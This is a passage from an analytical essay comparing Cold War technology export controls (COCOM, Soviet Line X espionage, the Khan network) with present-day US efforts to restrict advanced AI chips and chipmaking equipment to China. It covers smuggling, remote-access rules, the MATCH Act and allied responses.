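The stronger claims about the Toshiba machines conflict with the dates, because the machines cannot explain improvements that came before them. The Victor III submarines, much quieter than earlier Soviet designs, entered service from the late 1970s, but the first Toshiba machines were not in place until about the end of 1983. The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020) connects the Victor III with John Walker, an American who sold naval secrets to Moscow for nearly twenty years. His information reportedly showed the Soviets how easily the US Navy could hear their submarines. In March 1987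 Vice-Admiral Bruce DeMars, who was responsible for submarine warfare on the US naval staff, told a Senate committee that design changes had reduced noise from the newest submarines' equipment and from the water moving past their hulls. The machines may well have helped with propellers, since Toshiba employees in Leningrad saw one of a type suited to quiet submarines being cut.

### Line X and the Farewell documents

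The propeller machines were a small part of what the Soviet Union obtained. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two Soviet programmes. One collected documents and single samples for weapons designers, mostly through spies. The other bought production equipment in quantity, legally or illegally, for direct use in factories.

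The KGB created Directorate T in 1970 to collect foreign science and technology, and the directorate's officers abroad were known as Line X. In *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss recalls their methods from his time as a US National Security Council official. Known or suspected intelligence officers made up about a third of one 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation, and a Soviet visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

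Western governments learned the scale of this work from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated Directorate T's material in Moscow. He began working for French intelligence in 1981 under the code name Farewell and supplied about 4,000 KGB documents. Vetrov never fled to the West, so Weiss's term for him, "defector in place", is more accurate than the "defector" used in some accounts. He spied from his post until Soviet police arrested him for killing another KGB officer. The investigation uncovered his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him.

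His documents named more than 200 Line X officers. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and the collection network in Europe collapsed. The CIA also used Line X's list of wanted items to supply it with faulty versions, including computer chips and turbines for a gas pipeline. Weiss writes that the operation was a great success and that the Soviets never detected it, but he had proposed it himself.

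The most quoted estimate of the damage comes from the 1985 Pentagon publication. According to it, the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, largely because the Soviets had acquired Western chipmaking equipment. By its count, they had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces since the early 1970s, some of which had not been under export controls. US intelligence agencies prepared the analysis, but the Defense Department released it while campaigning for stricter controls, and a shrinking lead helped its case.

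The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, from the 1987 study that criticised COCOM's unanimity rule, gave a less alarming assessment. Its panel reviewed the intelligence and judged that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technologies and did not appear to be catching up. It also warned that Soviet officials might have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, included in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the Soviets about five years behind in military technology generally but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, later gave 15 years for computers and microelectronics together. These estimates cover different technologies and dates, but four to six years is at the low end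 and is not an agreed figure.

The panel thought espionage was the Soviets' most valuable channel for acquiring Western technology, and export licences do very little to stop a spy from copying a blueprint. Licensing and customs checks can do more to stop shipments of machines, but one West German dealer used more than 75 companies to buy equipment for the Soviets. When Swedish and West German officials intercepted his shipment of seven advanced computers in 1983, some of the equipment still got through. Customs officers had too much trade to inspect and often could not recognise mislabelled electronics. The panel put more hope in tips from companies, which might notice that a new customer made no commercial sense.

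### The Khan network

Line X mostly had to get goods out of countries that controlled them. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network also had parts made where controls were weak or absent. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s. He used them for Pakistan's bomb programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

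For the Libyan order, a Malaysian engineering company made thousands of centrifuge components, which the network shipped through Dubai. The company said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no comprehensive law on dual-use exports, so the group's lists had little effect there.

American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network for some time. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Two months later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports that could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Malaysia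 passed a comprehensive export control law in 2010.

Governments that want to stop chip smuggling have no such resolution to invoke, and China could veto one. But they have an advantage in manufacturing, because only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced AI chips, whereas an ordinary engineering company could make many centrifuge parts. Those factories can still end up supplying the wrong customer. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* notes that TSMC may have made millions of controlled AI chips for Huawei despite the restrictions.

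### Smuggled AI chips

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers had to rely on press reports of particular deals and other public evidence. Given the wide range, the estimate shows only that smuggling was probably substantial.

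Prosecutors have uncovered far fewer smuggled chips. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. American authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. If each chip cost about $30,000, the scheme involved roughly 5,000 of them, or less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for 2024. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200.

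In the other case, Cadence, an American maker of chip design tools, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university, which had bought the tools under another name. As with Toshiba Machine, some Cadence employees knew who the real customer was. A large company with an American business to protect has much more to lose from such a case than a small trader, who can close one company and open another.

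BIS has few people to look for these cases. In 2025 it had a budget of about $191 million for all its work, and a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia. It also doesn't know where exported AI chips are once they leave the seller. Galeev and Sastry identify the same weakness in COCOM, whose members often lost track of controlled goods after they left the factory. They support Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird's proposal for a registry of who holds each chip. An owner could still lie to the registry, but an inspector could ask to see a particular chip and would know if it was missing.

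### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent computing power abroad instead of smuggling chips across a border. It can send its data and software to a data centre in another country, train an AI model there and download the result. COCOM had no close equivalent of this problem. Its officials worried about the transfer of know-how as well as machines, but a Soviet shipyard that wanted to cut its own propellers needed the milling machine on site.

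For years, American law did not restrict such rentals. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. From November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to receive advanced chips, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But the parent could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre.

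The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, needs the licence. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

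Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance, added up across data centres that work together as one. That is about 760 H100s, so companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power without a licence. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to the affected companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

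The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not publish its evidence against each of the five.

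Rented chips are in some ways easier to control than smuggled ones, because a large data centre is hard to hide and its operator can cut off a customer at any time. But it is difficult to establish who the customer is. Operators now have to look through layers of ownership, and BIS has to check their answers with the same small staff.

### What the buyer can do with the goods

Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that leaks did not decide the Cold War contest, because the Soviet Union obtained many of the technologies it wanted but its economy could not absorb, spread or commercialise them. If that is right, the comparison with China is discouraging for supporters of controls, because Chinese companies compete in world markets, hire engineers from abroad and are already building on the technology they acquire.

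The National Academies panel described how the Soviet system wasted the technology it obtained. Factory managers often ignored orders to innovate because they feared that a new process would make them miss their production quotas. Secrecy isolated research institutes from one another and from the design bureaus that needed their results. Copying also tied Soviet engineers to Western designs that were out of date by the time the copies worked. Galeev and Sastry add that Soviet agencies competed for smuggled machines, with a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. China has some of this waste too, since companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips that they use inefficiently, but Beijing is trying to coordinate them.

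Absorption depends on the item as well as the economy. The panel thought that copying a dense chip was usually unproductive because the manufacturing process was the hard part. Even American companies with full access to their own plans needed much time and care to reproduce a product at a foreign subsidiary. But a few pieces of production equipment could matter a great deal, because a factory could use them to make many other things. Lithography machines are an example.

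A buyer of AI chips, by contrast, needs only electricity, a data centre and competent programmers to use them, and China has all of these. The buyer doesn't need to copy the chips or build a factory around them, so a smuggled chip is useful almost at once, and the damage depends mainly on how many get through. The panel's reassurance that losing a few units of most products had little military significance may still hold for a few hundred chips, but it would not hold for several hundred thousand.

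The case for controls is therefore mostly about time and quantity. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded that COCOM "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, a former director of the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. Neither man could cleanly separate the embargo's effect from that of Soviet inefficiency.

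There is at least some evidence on chip quantities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, forecast to Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but he was defending his own policy. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that Huawei will still fall further behind Nvidia by 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

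Based on the median estimate of 140,000 chips, smuggling may have given China about as many chips as Kessler's figure for a year of Huawei's production, and many of the smuggled chips were probably better than Huawei's. Stronger enforcement could therefore make a real difference to China's supply while domestic output is low, but the effect would shrink as that output grows.

China's total computing capacity is also much smaller than America's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, found in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, and China about 15 per cent. Export controls are only part of the reason, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced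 chips and had never been money.

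## Getting other suppliers to join and comply

Even if the United States enforced its controls perfectly, China could still buy whatever other supplier countries chose to sell. A government that wants those countries to refuse can persuade them that the goods are dangerous, reward them for cooperating, or threaten their companies. The United States has used all three methods since 1949, often at the same time.

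### The stricter embargo on China

After China entered the Korean War, the United States stopped almost all trade with it and wanted its allies to go nearly as far. In 1952 COCOM's members set up a China Committee (ChinCom) and used it to embargo about 200 items that they were still willing to sell to the Soviet Union. Officials called this gap the China differential. It outlasted the war and widened in 1954, when the members cut the Soviet list but not the Chinese one.

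Britain and Japan wanted to trade with China, and pointed out that it could get many of the same goods through the Soviet Union by a longer route. President Eisenhower also had private doubts about controlling exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union, but Congress strongly supported the differential. When talks on a compromise failed, Britain announced on 30 May 1957 that it would apply the Soviet list to China. Most other members, including Japan, followed within months. The United States said it was disappointed and kept its own embargo until 1971, but did not punish anyone.

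COCOM's unanimity rule did not prevent this, because the committee could not make a government enforce a control it no longer believed in. But Britain stayed in COCOM and abandoned only the part of the embargo that it thought served American politics more than common security.

### The pipeline sanctions

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible. He barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. Several European manufacturers were building turbines to a General Electric design, and many of the affected companies had signed their contracts before the ban.

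European governments told their companies to deliver. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid four companies from obeying the American order. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors. A court in The Hague ruled that Sensor Nederland, which also had an American parent, had to supply seismic equipment destined for the Soviet Union. The European Community told Washington that the measures violated international law. Europeans also resented Reagan's decision the year before to end an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union.

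The United States cut some of the companies off from American goods, but Reagan withdrew the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982. He said the allies had agreed to study the security risks of trade with the East and to strengthen COCOM. France immediately denied being part of any such agreement, and the pipeline went ahead.

The United States considered the companies legally bound by its sanctions, but their own governments had more power over them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that such extraterritorial controls caused political crises in American alliances, even though COCOM's members faced a clearer common threat than today's suppliers do.

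### China's missile pledges

The United States had more success getting China to restrain its missile exports, although China never joined the MTCR. In 1991 Washington imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for helping Pakistan's missile programme. The sanctions held up exports of American satellites and fast computers to China. China promised to observe the MTCR's guidelines, and Washington lifted the sanctions in 1992 but imposed new ones in 1993 over further transfers to Pakistan. In October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles that reached the MTCR's payload and range limits, and Washington lifted the 1993 sanctions.

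China made a broader pledge in November 2000. In return, the United States waived sanctions for past transfers and agreed to resume work on licences to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. In 2002 China published missile export regulations with a control list close to the MTCR's. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not agree to admit it, partly because the United States doubted that Beijing controlled its own exporters.

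The repeated sanctions suggest that China's early promises were weak or that it interpreted them narrowly. Still, penalties and access to a market it wanted eventually led China to adopt an export control law and a control list. This bargain has limited use as a model for the current chip controls because China is their target. It may matter more if Chinese companies begin to export advanced AI chips in quantity and the United States wants them to refuse certain buyers.

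### What Japan and the Netherlands adopted in 2023

Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment within a year of the American rules of October 2022. Japan's controls on 23 more types of equipment took effect on 23 July 2023, and the new Dutch controls followed on 1 September. The Dutch controls covered ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print most of the layers in modern chips, and some equipment for depositing thin films. The Dutch government was already withholding ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, from Chinese buyers. Neither government formally named China as the target. Japan made licensing easier for exports to 42 friendly countries, but not China, while the Dutch rule applied to all exports outside the EU.

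Kevin Wolf, a former senior US Commerce Department official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein wrote in 2022 that allies had long said their laws allowed them to control little beyond the items on the regimes' lists. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that allies generally can add other items. The laws support this finding. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Dutch government cited it in 2023. Japan acted under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which dates from 1949. Both governments could therefore have acted before Washington asked, but they mainly lacked the will to do so.

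Wolf and Weinstein were more accurate about other kinds of control. According to CSIS, EU states have no equivalent of the American Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that can receive controlled goods only under licence, so they have to use sanctions law instead. Japan has a list of foreign users, but it covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Taiwan is the only ally that applies advanced chip controls to China as a whole, and it does so only in part.

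The largest gap was servicing, which a lithography machine needs long after the sale. In October 2022 the United States also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. The allies have no general equivalent of that rule, so Dutch and Japanese engineers could keep many existing machines running after their governments restricted sales of new ones.

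### How the foreign direct product rule works

The United States can also try to control the foreign company directly. US export law normally covers goods that leave the United States, American goods that someone re-exports from elsewhere, and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule adds goods made abroad that may contain no American parts at all. BIS applies it in the following steps:

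1. BIS looks at how the foreign company made the product. The rule can apply if the company used certain American technology or software directly. It can also apply if the factory, or a major machine in it, is itself a product of that technology or software.
2. BIS then checks whether the product, the destination and sometimes the customer fall within one of the rule's versions. One version covers Huawei and related companies, for example, and another covers advanced chips for China.
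3. If both conditions are met, the foreign company needs an American licence, even to ship goods from its own country to a third one.
4. A company that ships without a licence risks fines and the loss of access to American goods and technology.

The foreign direct product rule is effective because it covers chips made abroad with American equipment. TSMC depends on that equipment, and when BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer.

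In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. BIS counts chips made with American machines as American for this purpose, and CSIS concludes that this covers effectively every chip. But BIS exempted equipment from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption rewarded governments that controlled their own exports and let BIS avoid a dispute with them.

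### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress now want to attach a deadline to that arrangement, and in April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Under the version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), American agencies would first identify "key chokepoint" equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot make in comparable quality and volume, along with the factories in those countries that make advanced chips. American diplomats would then ask allied suppliers to block sales of the equipment to anywhere in those countries, and to restrict other sales and servicing at the listed factories.

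If an ally did not comply in time, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself, by claiming jurisdiction over the foreign machines or by restricting the American components inside them. It could lift these controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

The April text gave allies 240 days, with one possible extension of 60. The version under negotiation in late November gave them 150, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). That is about half the time Japan and the Netherlands took for their 2023 controls. Japan's took effect 289 days after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch controls took effect after 329 days. Both governments now have experience and could amend existing rules, but the bill would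 also require much more, including controls on particular factories, for which EU states lack an obvious legal tool.

Supporters of the bill make a good argument that the present controls have gaps. A ban on sales to selected factories is hard to enforce if a company can move equipment between its sites, and each month of negotiation gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. American equipment makers also have a commercial interest, and the House text lists a "level global playing field" as a goal. One clause bars reading the act as requiring controls on American companies that their competitors in allied countries do not face.

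The Dutch government objects mainly to the way the US is trying to restrict ASML's sales. In mid-November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He said ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. Sjoerdsma added that if Congress passed the bill, he would ask the Trump administration not to enforce it.

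Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month. Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) adds that Dutch and European officials think the bill would speed up China's development of rival technology. The Dutch parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that Washington could damage the lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should consult and agree on such controls. By 5 December, Jetten had also announced a direct appeal to Congress.

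China has been trying to replace ASML's machines since well before this bill, so the warning about rival technology is weaker than it sounds. The objection about consultation is more serious. If the Dutch government comes to see the controls as imposed by the United States, it has less reason to look for violations or share intelligence about them. Washington has more leverage over ASML than it had over the pipeline companies. The French company Alsthom could make the turbine rotors that General Electric was no longer allowed to ship, whereas ASML makes the light sources for its lithography machines in San Diego. The House text mentions deep-ultraviolet light sources as possible chokepoint equipment. If ASML could not get these parts, a Dutch order to deliver its machines would not help.

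As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with bills on chip sales and chip tracking. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that negotiators had replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (Dagblad010, 2026) predicted a vote in mid-December and said the measure had almost no chance of defeat while it stayed in the defence bill. If the president signed the bill in late December, the 150 days would end in the second half of May 2027.

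### Weaponized interdependence and China's minerals

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). The foreign direct product rule relies on the chokepoint effect, because chip factories everywhere use American technology.

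Under the theory, countries other than the United States can also hold this power. China produces almost all of the world's primary gallium and most of its refined germanium, which manufacturers use in chips, optics and other electronics. It also dominates the refining of rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that expanded Beijing's economic security powers. They allow controls on particular countries and on goods outside China, and a 2024 regulation added an equivalent of the US Entity List.

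China first used its mineral supply against the chip controls in July 2023, when it announced export licensing for gallium and germanium a few days after the Dutch published their rule. The Dutch controls still took effect on schedule. In December 2024, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, one day after a large expansion of American chip controls. The Biden administration issued more chip controls in January 2025.

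Restrictions on rare earths had a much larger effect. In April 2025 China responded to President Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Within about two months, shortages had stopped production at some car factories in several countries. American officials then negotiated for supplies, and in July Nvidia announced that the US government would let it resume sales of the H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had tied the sales to the agreement on magnets.

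This supports Farrell and Newman, but it also suggests a condition missing from their description of hubs. China was dominant in all these materials, but only the magnet controls quickly hurt large employers that had no ready substitute. The H20 decision also came about because Nvidia had lobbied hard for it and some officials wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American chips. China's controls probably helped change American policy, though it is hard to separate their effect from that of Nvidia's lobbying.

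In October 2025, China went further and announced that it would require licenses for some foreign-made products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths or used Chinese rare-earth technology. This closely copied the American rule. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, China suspended the new measures for a year, and the United States suspended a recent expansion of the Entity List.

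China can also retaliate against American allies, which have less leverage than the United States. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. A supplier regime that means giving up sales to China would be more attractive to the Netherlands or Japan if the other members promised to help them when China retaliates.

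### Proposals for a new group

Wolf and Weinstein proposed a fifth export control regime in May 2022, after dozens of countries had coordinated controls on Russia. Others prefer to use the Wassenaar Arrangement without Russia. Russia would have to consent to its own removal, so they would build on the existing practice of countries adopting blocked controls nationally. CSIS calls this practice "Wassenaar minus one".

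AI governance researchers have also borrowed from nuclear controls. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether countries regulate AI adequately. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) starts from Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully. Both proposals resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, because both would make access to the goods depend on how the buyer governs its whole programme.

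| Proposal | Members | Powers | Reason to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein | Technologically advanced democracies in North America, Europe and Asia | Common controls on goods, users and uses, aimed at named countries where necessary | Easier trade among members and exemption from most American extraterritorial controls |
| Wassenaar without Russia | Willing Wassenaar members | Each government adopts the agreed items itself; nobody can veto them | Exemptions from some American licences for countries with equivalent controls |
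| Trager and colleagues | Any country that passes certification | Members restrict AI chip exports to uncertified countries and imports that rely on their AI | Access to chips and export markets |
| O'Keefe | The United States and its allies at first, then others that accept the terms | Joint safety rules for advanced AI, with chips withheld from countries that would undermine them | Access to chips and a share of AI's benefits |

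The NSG model is the hardest to apply to AI chips because the NSG can rely on IAEA inspectors to check a buyer's nuclear material, but no comparable body inspects data centres. The NSG's waiver for India also suggests that a powerful member would seek exceptions for countries it wanted as partners.

Wolf and Weinstein argue for a formal group on practical grounds. They warn that informal cooperation will fade unless governments write it into their laws and schedules, and that separate national rules will burden companies. They would start small, with members writing down the controls on Russia that they already share. Members would then agree to restrict unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes. Each member would also have to give its officials the legal power to control exports to particular users and countries, which would fill the gaps that CSIS found in Europe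 and Japan.

Lind and Mastanduno's history gives reasons to doubt that such a regime would last. COCOM's members faced a common military threat and traded relatively little with the Soviet bloc, yet they still quarrelled. China threatens American allies less directly than the Soviet Union did, and those allies have much more trade with China to lose. Lind and Mastanduno describe the present consensus as narrow and fragile, and think it depends on Washington keeping the controls selective. Wolf and Weinstein concede that China is a far more complicated case than Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

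But Lind and Mastanduno's worry about expanding controls also supports giving allies a formal vote, as COCOM did. Informal deals give the Dutch no protection against expanding controls, as the MATCH Act shows. Exemption from American extraterritorial rules would now be very valuable to the Netherlands, but the United States would have to accept limits on its freedom to act.

Pax Silica, the group that the United States has actually created, asks for much less. It began in December 2025 with a declaration signed by Japan, South Korea, Britain and several other partners. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, the same month that Sjoerdsma went to Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act. Participants say they will reduce risky dependencies, cooperate on projects from minerals to data centres, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not legally binding.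 It sets no common control list, does not require any member to refuse a sale, and does not protect members from American extraterritorial controls.
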